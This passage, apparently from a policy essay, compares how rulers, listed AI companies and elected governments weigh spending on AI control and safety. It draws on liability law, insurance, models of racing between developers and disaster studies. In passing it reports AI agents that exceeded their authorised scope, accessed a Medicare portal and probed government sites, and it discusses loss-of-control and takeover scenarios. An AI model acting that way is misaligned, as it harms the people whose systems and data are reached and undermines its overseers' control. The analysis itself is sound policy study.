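Another question was about a project that would return 16% when the company's capital cost 12%. The project was clearly worth doing but would reduce that quarter's earnings by ten cents a share. The executives put the average chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still exactly meet analysts' expectations, and at 59% if the project would make it miss them. One executive said they would lose their job if they missed the target.

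Only 10.4% of the executives who received the survey answered, and they were describing hypothetical decisions. Still, executives seldom exaggerate their willingness to waste their employer's money, so the true figures could be higher. Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2012), in *Earnings Quality*, later surveyed 169 chief financial officers of listed companies and reported that about 20% of firms manage their earnings. That survey did not repeat the earlier questions, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the figures on spending cuts.

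AI companies are starting to face this kind of scrutiny. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), it raised more than $107 billion, including private placements, and its shares closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI may list as early as 2027. Testing and control research are largely discretionary spending, so a listed developer about to miss its target could save money by postponing them.

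The effect of being listed is easy to overstate, though. The few executives of private firms in the survey by Graham and colleagues answered much like those of public firms: 86.4% of them would cut discretionary spending and 59.1% would delay a project. Industry seemed to matter more. Among listed technology firms, 90% would cut spending and 72% would delay a project, compared with 79% and 53% of other listed firms. Private AI companies also have to impress investors whenever they raise money, and Alphabet, which owns Google's AI laboratory, has been listed since 2004.

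In principle, a share price could make a company look further ahead. The price depends on profits that investors expect many years from now, so an investor who foresaw a ruinous loss of control in 2035 would pay less for the shares today. But investors can read a company's earnings every quarter, while they can seldom tell how well it could stop its own models. Anthropic's prospectus did warn them, as The Paypers notes, that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the mechanisms for overseeing it. Investors can also sell at any time, so they only need to look as far ahead as the next buyer does.

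### Old rulers in a hurry

A constant 5% risk of losing office doesn't account for rulers growing old. A man in his mid-seventies has roughly a 4% chance of dying within a year. Adding this to the secure ruler's political risk reduces his chance of still ruling in ten years from 0.60 to 0.40, and the control programme's value to him from 12 to 8, which is less than it costs. Even these lower figures are too high, because his risk of death will rise every year.

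Old age might also make him want advanced AI sooner, if he thought it could lengthen his life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He supposes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 by keeping their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it would then increase their life expectancy unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone.

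The effect of age is easier to see if success would add only 20 years of life. Someone who expects 40 more years should then accept a risk of death of up to 33%, because a two-thirds chance of 60 years averages 40 years. A ruler who expects only ten more years should accept up to 67%, because a one-third chance of 30 years averages ten.

An old ruler also has more to lose by waiting for better safety measures. Suppose one more year of safety work would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 18%. An official with a 1% chance of dying that year would raise his chance of living to see a successful launch from 80% to about 81% by waiting. A ruler with a 4% chance of dying that year would lower his from 80% to about 79%. The delay is therefore worthwhile for the official but not for the ruler, even though both want to live and believe the same forecast.

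*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches a related conclusion, that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity. Haggstrom finds the case for rushing abhorrent. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not endorse the paper's perspective, which considers only people who already exist, as his all-things-considered view. These are reasons why a ruler ought not to gamble with everyone else's lives, but they don't make the gamble less attractive to a selfish ruler.

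Some evidence suggests that old rulers think about living longer. In September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, both then 72, talking on their way to a military parade in Beijing. Putin's interpreter said that repeated organ transplants might make people younger and even immortal, and Xi replied that some people predict lifespans of 150 years this century. Neither mentioned AI, and a few remarks are very weak evidence about policy.

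A ruler's wish for a longer life would give him a reason to hurry AI only if he expected it to deliver the treatments in time. He might also get them from narrower medical systems that pose little danger of a takeover, and then his age would give him no reason to hurry the more dangerous ones. Bostrom adds that people who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, because they value the extra centuries less than the years they could lose now. An old dictator who mainly wants to enjoy the power he already has could therefore be quite careful.

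Elected leaders grow old too. Donald Trump turned 80 in June 2026, but term limits require him to leave office whatever his health. A ruler for life may make decisions about AI throughout his seventies and eighties, with nobody able to make him retire.

### Heirs, parties and founders

A ruler may care about what happens after his death if his child will inherit his position. Olson thinks this is one reason people once favoured dynasties, even though a king's son is very unlikely to be the most talented candidate. In the example of the ageing ruler, the programme was worth 8 because he might die before the harm came. It would be worth about 10, just enough to cover its cost, if his heir would take over with the same 5% yearly risk of losing power and the ruler cared about the heir's position half as much as his own.

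But Olson also explains why most autocrats cannot count on an orderly succession. Any body strong enough to install the next ruler could remove the present one, so a ruler with absolute power cannot allow it to exist. A named heir can become a rival too. Xi began a third term as Party leader in 2022 without naming a successor.

A party's horizon can be longer still. The Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949. If its risk of losing power were 1% a year, the programme would be worth 18 to it even for a harm due in ten years. The party's longer horizon helps only if the leader acts on it instead of his own, which he is more likely to do if colleagues can replace him. Parties can have a similar effect in democracies. Corrales and Stokes report that Andrés Manuel López Obrador accepted Mexico's term limit partly because his successor would be someone he had chosen from his own party.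 In Ecuador, however, the president's successor reversed his policies and redemocratised the country.

Democracies can also protect long-term interests without relying on how far ahead their leaders look. Olson observes that people in secure democracies set up trusts for their great-grandchildren because they expect courts to enforce the trusts long after the current government has left office. A law requiring developers to keep their AI systems controllable might also outlast the government that passed it, if later governments did not repeal it.

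Founders who keep control of their company can ignore a bad quarter. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through shares with extra voting rights. Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). That gives them a large financial interest in its future, but 10% of the shares would not normally be enough to outvote the other shareholders. In 2023 Anthropic announced another safeguard, a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees own no shares and would eventually choose a majority of the company's directors. The trustees need not worry about the share price, but they also lose no money if the company fails.

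## Companies and harm they would not have to pay for

If Anthropic failed, its founders could lose the full value of their shares, but under limited liability they could not lose more than that as shareholders. When a company cannot pay what it owes, its victims can claim whatever it owns, but they normally cannot pursue the shareholders' homes and savings. This rule encourages people to invest in businesses they don't run. It also means that once an accident has bankrupted a company, its shareholders lose no more money from any further harm.

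### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for harm it is legally liable for. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same as if he had caused only $30,000 of harm, so liability gives him no reason to take more care to avoid the larger accident. Shavell distinguishes two consequences. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, when it would have built something else if it had to cover the whole loss. It might also spend too little on running the plant safely.

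The control programme from the earlier example, which costs 10 and cuts the risk from 5% to 3%, is worth 20 to someone who would bear the full loss of 1,000. A company whose losses stop at 300 gains only 0.02 × 300 = 6 from it, so it declines. The other 14 of the benefit would have gone to people outside the company, who have no say in its budget. The company would need at least 500 at stake for the programme to be worth its cost. A dictator who would bear the whole 1,000 would buy it, and this is the clearest case in which he has a stronger incentive than a company.

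The example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell shows that negligence gives a judgment-proof company a stronger incentive to take care, because it owes nothing if it takes enough. Suppose courts treat the programme as the minimum care the law requires. Without the programme, the company has a 5% chance of losing 300, an expected loss of 15. With it, the company pays 10 and owes nothing even if control fails, so it buys the programme. Under strict liability, it would pay 10 for the programme and still have a 3% chance of losing 300, an expected total of 19, so it would do better not to buy it. But the negligence rule helps only if judges can tell what proper care is, and AI researchers disagree about how to control the most advanced systems.

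Whether the leading developers could pay the damages from an accident depends on its size. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether they could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, many start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to if their investors continued to support them. His figures are already out of date. He valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, and it has since listed at more than $2 trillion.

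A developer of that size could survive a $20 billion judgment. But its market value reflects the profits that investors expect, and an accident that led to claims for trillions of dollars would probably destroy those expectations, leaving the company with much less to pay victims.

### When no court is left to award damages

Damages deter a company only if it expects to pay them. A large developer could expect to pay in full if its AI system did $10 billion of harm. If the system did $5 trillion of harm, the developer would lose everything it owned, and the victims would not be compensated for the rest. If the system killed everyone, the developer would pay nothing, because nobody would be left to sue.

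Gabriel Weil, a law professor, calls such catastrophes uninsurable. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he points out that either a damages award would bankrupt the company or there would be no functioning legal system to award damages. Requiring developers to pay full compensation therefore gives them no additional reason to prevent the worst outcome.

Insurers would not pay for much of this harm either. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects nearly all existing policies to exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Many of the ways an AI catastrophe might unfold fall under these exclusions. Governments often cover risks that insurers will not, but Trout notes that an existential catastrophe would leave governments unable to pay too.

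### The race between developers

Developers may neglect safety even if they would lose everything in a disaster, because they are afraid that a rival will win. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so more safety makes it slower. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

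A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of *n* teams reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams go on cutting safety until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens when

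s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Adding teams lowers *s* because each team expects to win less often and so has less to lose from making its own victory dangerous. A larger μ raises *s*, since skill then matters more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows results from their formulas for a race with μ = 2 and the highest enmity, *e* = 1.

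| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and it chooses a level of safety equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, so a narrow lead means a dangerous AI. Reducing *e* to 0.5 lowers the risk from 60% to 20% for five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability. Adding teams nearly always raises the risk. The exception is a race in which teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because only the weak teams then take risks and a larger field makes it less likely that one of them wins.

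These results depend on the strong assumptions that every team makes one choice, the winner takes everything, more safety always means less speed, and no team can see a rival slow down and respond. The model also leaves out liability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that every firm in the model gets the same payoff of zero after a disaster. The teams cut safety even though a disaster is their worst outcome, so making a company bear the full harm would not end the race. The teams could also be two governments, which would have the same reason to cut safety whether or not a dictator led one of them.

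In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that choose repeatedly rather than only once. Two firms develop a technology that grows more dangerous as it advances. Either can stop for good and keep earning from what it has already built, but a disaster would leave both with nothing. A firm wants to continue as long as the next step would raise its future profits by a larger percentage than the risk of disaster it adds. If another month of work would raise all future profits by 3% and carries a 2% risk of disaster, the firm continues. Once another month would add only 1%, it would prefer to stop if its rival stops too. Harm to outsiders doesn't affect its decision, because a disaster leaves the firm with nothing however many people it kills.

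If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, neither goes past the point where both would prefer to stop. If the news travels too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. They are certain to do so if the news is delayed and each thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop. Faster news doesn't always help, because each firm may then be tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

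Under the two models, it is therefore dangerous for developers to know how capable their rivals are, but usually helpful to know whether those rivals have stopped. On this reasoning, a company that has paused should let others verify the pause but be more careful about advertising how close it is to a breakthrough.

Fudenberg and Koh open with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Both described the problem as one of coordination, and neither suggested he would stop alone.

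### Proposals to make developers pay

Weil proposes charging companies for near misses because the catastrophes themselves are uninsurable. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages would be $10 million. If the court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost was $2 billion. Weil would award this sum as punitive damages, $20 million to each victim, so that the company pays for the risk before a catastrophe that could leave no court to enforce payment.

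Weil acknowledges that this would require a major change in American law. Punitive damages usually require proof of malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award large multiples of the ordinary damages. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the ordinary damages, which Trout thinks could be unconstitutional. Trout also expects courts' estimates of catastrophic risk to vary wildly, and suspects that companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such estimates, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how a particular system failed.

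A greater difficulty is that catastrophes may not come with near misses. The $2 billion award matches the risk only if every such deployment ends in a lawsuit. If only one in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect, and fewer companies could pay it. Companies might also learn to prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits without making the large ones less likely. In the online discussion *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and says damages should depend heavily on how closely the two kinds of failure are linked.

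Compulsory insurance would make a company pay before anything goes wrong. In the worked example, full cover for a loss of 1,000 would cost 50 a year without the control programme and 30 with it, ignoring the insurer's own costs. The company would save 20 by spending 10, so it would buy the programme. But Shavell shows that this works only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. If the insurer can't, it charges the same premium either way and the company gains nothing from taking care. Insurance could then do harm, because a company with 300 of its own money at stake would pay 4 for a precaution worth 6 to it, but would not buy that precaution once it had full cover.

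AI insurers have few past accidents to estimate risk from. Trout is more hopeful about insurance for catastrophic risks than for ordinary ones, because insurers would have to pool their money to cover catastrophes and would have good reason to inspect developers. He now works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit if he were right. Compulsory cover would also keep some small developers out of the market. Shavell (2005) observes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that financial requirements can exclude firms whose activities are worth the risk. Weil treats exclusion as part of the purpose. He would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities, and a developer that could neither persuade an insurer nor raise the capital itself could not deploy the model.

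No private insurer could cover extinction. Trout therefore proposes that developers pay the government a fee before each large training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk. Because the government would collect the money in advance, the deterrent wouldn't depend on courts surviving the disaster. Developers know the most about their own systems but could lower their fees by understating the risk, so Trout suggests either paying them generously for honest answers or ignoring each company's answer when setting its own fee. Even honest experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the fee might be many times too high or too low.

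Weil also favours strict liability. Under the negligence rule, a developer only has to follow established safety practices, and Weil argues that these are not enough when nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliable. A company that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for better methods. The usual objection is that strict liability slows innovation, and Weil proposes subsidies for useful research in response. A more serious objection, suggested by Shavell's analysis, is that a company that could not pay for a catastrophe may take less care under strict liability than under a well-enforced negligence rule. Strict liability therefore needs insurance or large reserves behind it.

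The nuclear industry is a precedent for combining several of these ideas. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required American nuclear operators to carry insurance and limited what they would owe after an accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the limit is the maximum insurance available to the industry. In Europe, the Paris Convention combines at least €700 million of private insurance with at least €500 million of national cover and €300 million from states acting together, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

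*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a similar scheme for AI, in which the developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap well above what it could pay by itself. Trout admires the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another. When one utility's chief executive ignored warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the regulator, which led to his dismissal.

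Weil rejects the nuclear precedent because engineers know how to run a nuclear plant safely and regulators can write that knowledge into rules, so the cap on operators' liability matters less. Nobody can write equivalent rules for advanced AI, so he wants developers to bear the whole risk. Trout defends the precedent by arguing that bankruptcy already caps what developers pay. If the law made the company in the worked example insure for 600 instead of risking only its own 300, and the insurer could check its precautions, the control programme would be worth 12 to the company, which would go ahead with it. That would be an improvement, although the remaining 400 would still fall on others.

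Most of this was still only proposed in 2026. In February, Weil presented strict liability, scaled insurance and his form of punitive damages as a proposed framework (Harvard, 2026). In the United States, people harmed by an AI system mostly had to rely on ordinary state law on negligence and defective products, because state laws on frontier AI rely mainly on disclosure and fines. The European Union had gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets people claim for injury, damaged property and lost data without proving fault, though they still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The European Commission dropped a separate AI liability directive in 2025. The revised directive doesn't require developers to insure against a catastrophe, and Trout reports that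 a growing number of insurers now exclude AI losses from their policies.

### What the companies did in 2026

A judgment-proof company in a race should sacrifice very little to prevent a rare disaster, and Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 fits this prediction. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it withdrew the promise and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to how the strongest team behaves in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where it takes more safety precautions when its lead is larger. Anthropic had written the promise itself and could change it without asking anyone who might be harmed.

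OpenAI was late in telling Australia that one of its agents had gained access to a Medicare portal. Prompt notice helps the people affected limit the damage but mostly embarrasses the company, so a self-interested company will tend to delay. This is weaker evidence than Anthropic's decision, because a company may also be slow to report an incident it doesn't yet understand. The delay also came after the failure, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI had spent on preventing one.

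Other decisions are harder to reconcile with the prediction. OpenAI halted part of the training of its newest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, along with outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. In September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

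Shelving a nearly finished model is the most impressive of these decisions, because OpenAI gave up sales and let its rivals gain time. No court had ordered it to do this, and the rivals had not agreed to wait. A company that cared only about beating its rivals would have released the model.

However, the pauses followed accidents, and most lasted a few weeks. Customers would also have reason to avoid an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI may have been protecting its business as much as the public. Anthropic's abandoned promise was meant for dangers that had not yet caused any harm. The companies' conduct suggests that they will accept real losses to deal with visible failures, but are less willing to commit in advance to stopping for a danger that nobody has yet experienced. Loss of control could begin with visible failures, and this behaviour would then be a useful protection,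 but it would be little help against a system that behaved well until it was too late to stop it.

### Reasons to be careful without liability

Customers give developers a strong incentive to improve everyday safety. Trout observes that banks and other cautious businesses are reluctant to use AI models because they invent facts, so a developer that fixed this would gain sales. Some work on controllability also pays for itself, since businesses want agents that follow instructions. But customers can't easily tell which of two models is less likely to cause a catastrophe in ten years, and they have little reason to pay extra for the safer one if the other would endanger them whether or not they bought it.

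Employees of AI companies have more power over their employers than most workers do. Their skills are scarce, and California, where many of them work, does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. More than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave in November 2023 after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned. Employees can therefore overturn a decision quickly, but in this case they used their power to bring back the head of a fast-growing company. Employees who own shares in their company may also want it to keep growing.

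A serious accident would damage the developer's reputation and might lead to strict regulation. It would also hurt the developer's competitors, as the Three Mile Island accident hurt the rest of the American nuclear industry. Each company therefore has a reason to want the others to be careful, but it bears only part of the harm its own accident would do to the industry. If an accident would hurt five companies equally, each would consider only a fifth of the damage when deciding how careful to be. Nuclear operators dealt with this by inspecting one another, under the constant threat of regulation. AI developers could do the same, although it would be harder for companies racing to overtake one another.

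A founder who expected a loss of control to kill everyone would have the same selfish reason as any ruler to prevent it, because limited liability doesn't protect a founder's life. Yet some founders think a catastrophe is fairly likely and keep building. Trout cites Amodei's 2023 estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. Overconfidence in his own company's methods may partly explain this behaviour. Trout suspects that the most successful developers are often those who underestimate the risks most, because more cautious competitors spend less on the race.

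A founder could also go ahead despite judging the danger accurately. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which no shared catastrophe, however large, deters the players. Suppose the risk from all developers together is 20%, and one company's withdrawal would reduce it only to 19% because the others would carry on. A founder who counts his death as a loss of 1,000 gains 10 by withdrawing. If his company is worth 50 to him, he will stay in the race, even though he would give up as much as 200 to remove the danger altogether.

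A national government can do more about the same fear, because it can halt every developer in its territory at once. If half of the risk came from companies in one country, its leader could cut the total from 20% to 10% by halting them, which would be worth 100 to him at the same value of life. An elected leader could do this too, if she could get the law passed.

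## Elected governments and the politics of prevention

From the discussion so far, elected leaders seem to have weak incentives to prevent disasters, because they can expect to retire safely and voters may give them no credit for prevention. The best argument that they would still spend more on prevention than dictators is that they need the support of far more people, nearly all of whom want protection.

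### Many supporters or few

Selectorate theory, set out by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors in their 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*, turns this into a general account of politics. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the members whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is roughly all adult citizens, and the winning coalition is a large share of them. In a military junta, the winning coalition may be a few dozen officers.

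A leader can reward supporters privately, with money or contracts, or provide public goods that benefit everyone. Quiroz Flores and Smith (2012), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, explain that private rewards work well when there are few supporters to share them. Suppose a safety programme costs $100 million and is worth $100 to each resident. A president who needs ten million supporters could hand them only $10 each instead, so they would rather have the programme. A ruler who needs 1,000 supporters could give each of them $100,000, and they would rather have the money. The programme wins a leader more support than handouts when

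W × v > C

where W is the size of the winning coalition, v is what the programme is worth to each member, and C is its cost. People outside the coalition may benefit too, but the leader gains nothing from that.

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and Siverson also argue that leaders find it harder to stay in office in the mostly democratic systems where "good policy is also good politics". Under the theory, a dictator's supporters have a reason to put up with failure, because a rival who promises them more might drop them once in power.

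Debs and Goemans, who compiled the figures on how leaders fare after losing office, reject the theory's account of war. The theory implies that an elected leader has more to fear from defeat than a dictator does, because defeat is a failure of public policy. They argue that the outcome of a war affects an autocrat's hold on office much more than a democratic leader's. If so, the size of the winning coalition is a poor predictor of which leader a disaster would endanger.

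### Who benefits from controllable AI

Selectorate theory predicts that elected governments will spend more on controllable AI only if controllability is a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from its benefits and one person's benefit does not reduce another's. Preventing an AI system from killing everyone is a public good. But the theory gives autocrats no reason to neglect it, because their supporters would die too. Quiroz Flores and Smith expect autocrats to neglect natural disasters partly because few of their supporters will be hurt and they can easily compensate those who are. No ruler could compensate his supporters for an AI takeover that removed them all from power. If preventing a takeover were worth $200,000 to each of the 1,000 supporters in the example, W × v would be $200 million, and the ruler would do better to fund the programme than to hand out the money.

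The prediction works best for harms that fall mainly on ordinary people. An AI system might cut off power to a distant province or give thousands of hospital patients the wrong treatment. Few members of a small ruling group would suffer, whereas an elected leader would probably need the votes of many of the victims. By contrast, a ruler could pay for safeguards that protect only his own security service from a hijacked AI system. Such safeguards are close to a private good, and selectorate theory does not predict that he would economise on them.

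Much of the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe would go to foreigners, whose support neither elected leaders nor autocrats need to stay in power. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so American voters who considered only their own interests would pay only a small fraction of what the protection is worth to the world. But a country could still have enough at stake to act. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a superintelligence powerful enough to defeat a great power's armed forces would threaten the existence of the state that built it if that state lost control of it. The paper's case for restraint assumes that governments are well informed and want their states to survive, and it would apply to both democracies and dictatorships.

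Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, thought regimes differ in the kind of risk they try to limit. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe his distinction between societal risk, the risk of events that kill many people at once, and individual risk, one person's yearly chance of dying. Starr believed autocracies and armies give too much weight to societal risk because they want to preserve the regime, while democracies consider both. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. A limit on individual risk alone would treat scattered accidents at that rate the same as a yearly 1-in-10,000 chance that everyone dies. If Starr was right, an autocracy might neglect ordinary AI accidents but still take the risk of an AI takeover seriously.

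### Who dies in earthquakes

Natural disasters offer the closest evidence on how regimes prevent rare harms. Earthquakes are especially useful to study because governments can't affect their strength but can prevent most of the deaths by enforcing building codes. *Earthquake propensity and the politics of mortality prevention* (Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper, 2011) investigates why many governments don't enforce them.

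Keefer and colleagues studied earthquake deaths between 1960 and 2005, in years when a country had an earthquake of at least magnitude 5 on its territory or off its coast. They controlled for the strength and depth of the earthquakes and for each country's income and population. They measured how earthquake-prone a country was mainly from the strength of its earthquakes above magnitude 6. As a check, they also used earthquakes from 1900 to 1960, which governments could have known about before the study period began.

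Earthquakes of similar strength killed fewer people in countries that had them more often, presumably because those countries had more reason to prepare. But poor countries, corrupt governments and autocracies with weakly institutionalised ruling parties responded less to the danger. The working-paper version of *Earthquake propensity and the politics of mortality prevention* reports that younger democracies also responded less than older ones, and that autocracies with highly institutionalised parties had lower mortality than other autocracies at any level of earthquake risk. These findings support the idea that an organised party makes an autocracy more careful, and suggest that elections alone are not enough to make a government prepare.

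China has an old and highly organised ruling party, yet the 2008 Sichuan earthquake killed almost 90,000 people. One very strong earthquake can't refute a statistical result, but it shows that a strong party doesn't guarantee good building standards.

Plümper and Neumayer (2011) argue in *From the Political Economy Newsletter* that autocrats care mainly about a small, rich elite, who usually live in sturdier buildings and whom the government can compensate for damage. This explanation fits selectorate theory. Quiroz Flores and Smith found a similar pattern across all kinds of natural disaster, using about 5,000 records that each covered one country in one year. Fewer people died where winning coalitions were large. Greater wealth also went with better protection in these countries, but had no clear effect where coalitions were small.

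Democracies replaced their leader in 40% of all two-year periods between 1976 and 2007, but in 91% of those that followed an earthquake with more than 200 deaths, according to a Foreign Affairs article by Alastair Smith and Alejandro Quiroz Flores (reposted by Probe International, 2010). In other countries, the figures were 22% and 24%.

A deadly earthquake was associated with a 51-percentage-point rise in the chance of losing office for elected leaders and a two-point rise for autocrats. Losing office would have to be about 25 times as bad for an autocrat to give both equally strong reasons to prevent earthquake deaths. A leader removed by force is about ten times as likely to suffer exile, prison or death as one who leaves in the regular way. He also loses more power and money, so a factor of 25 is possible for some dictators. But on these figures, elected leaders may well have more to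 fear from a deadly earthquake, even though losing office would harm them less.

The 91% figure probably rests on few cases, since earthquakes seldom kill that many people in a democracy. Governments that failed to prevent so many deaths may also have governed unusually badly in other ways that cost their leaders their jobs. Smith and Quiroz Flores offer a more direct comparison from Peru. An earthquake killed about 66,000 people there in 1970 under a military government, while a stronger one in 2001 killed fewer than 150 under a democracy with almost the same income per head. But the area struck in 1970 was about twice as densely populated, and that earthquake set off an avalanche that buried the town of Yungay.

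Disasters can still be dangerous for autocrats. Quiroz Flores and Smith found that autocrats who faced more disasters lost office sooner, although the number of deaths made little difference. They think this is because disasters bring discontented people together, which makes protest easier. A ruler in this position has a stronger incentive to stop survivors from gathering than to save their lives. After Cyclone Nargis killed 138,000 people in Myanmar in 2008, the army drove survivors out of makeshift camps, schools and monasteries, and the military regime remained in power.

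Autocrats do protect the places that matter to them. *Protecting People from Natural Disasters* (Quiroz Flores, 2018) found that countries with coastal capitals installed more sea-level monitoring stations, whatever their political system. It also found that governments with large coalitions protected people more widely.

This may explain why autocrats survive earthquakes more easily than lost wars. Defeat weakens the army and shows potential plotters that the ruler is vulnerable, but deaths in a remote province do neither. By the same logic, a dictator would have a strong reason to prevent an AI failure that disabled his security forces, but an elected leader would have a stronger reason than a dictator to prevent one that killed patients in provincial hospitals.

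### A danger with no history

Plümper and Neumayer contrast Japan, which knows that it will have more earthquakes, with Spain, where few policymakers have given them any thought. In May 2011 an earthquake of only magnitude 5.1 killed nine people in the Spanish town of Lorca, partly because it was very shallow. Plümper and Neumayer argue that where the danger is low, governments lose support by imposing strict building codes because more voters consider them unnecessary.

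With AI, every country is more like Spain, because there have been no past takeovers from which to estimate the chance of one. The earthquake studies show that some governments respond better to a danger they can recognise, which is weak evidence about how they would respond to one that many people doubt exists. Elections might make prevention harder, because voters can punish a leader for expensive precautions they consider pointless.

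Smaller failures may help voters recognise the danger. Turkey had two large earthquakes in 1999. The first, in August, killed 17,000 people, and the prime minister almost lost his job because of public anger. By November the government had created a crisis centre and could deploy the army quickly, and the second earthquake killed fewer than 1,000. It struck a less populous area, so better organisation explains only part of the difference. Still, the government had a strong incentive to learn from its failure. The AI incidents of 2026 could have a similar effect, but only if a loss of control would begin with failures like these.

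### Publicity and its limits

Democracies are better at making failures public. Quiroz Flores and Smith cite Amartya Sen's argument that elections and a free press give governments good reason to prevent famine. They also cite Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess, who found that Indian state governments responded more to disasters where people had better access to information and politicians were more accountable to voters.

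The Hugging Face incident illustrates the mechanism. OpenAI's chief executive was soon meeting lawmakers, and the publicity may have encouraged the pauses in training that followed. In a dictatorship, the company and its regulator could have hidden such a failure from the public, and perhaps from the ruler too.

But an elected government loses this advantage if it develops AI in secret. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would require fast, secret development, leaving the public without a say. They add that whoever controlled such a system could gain more domestic power than democratic institutions could check, and some elected leaders might welcome that. A president who treated AI as a secret weapon would face little more scrutiny than a dictator until something went badly wrong.

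### Who can say no

A democracy also has many people who can block a decision, which is often a disadvantage for safety. In the US, either house of Congress can reject a bill to regulate AI, and the president can veto it. When no law passes, the president can blame Congress, and members of Congress can blame each other. If voters hold the president responsible for only half of a disaster that federal law might have prevented, she has only half as much electoral reason to prevent it.

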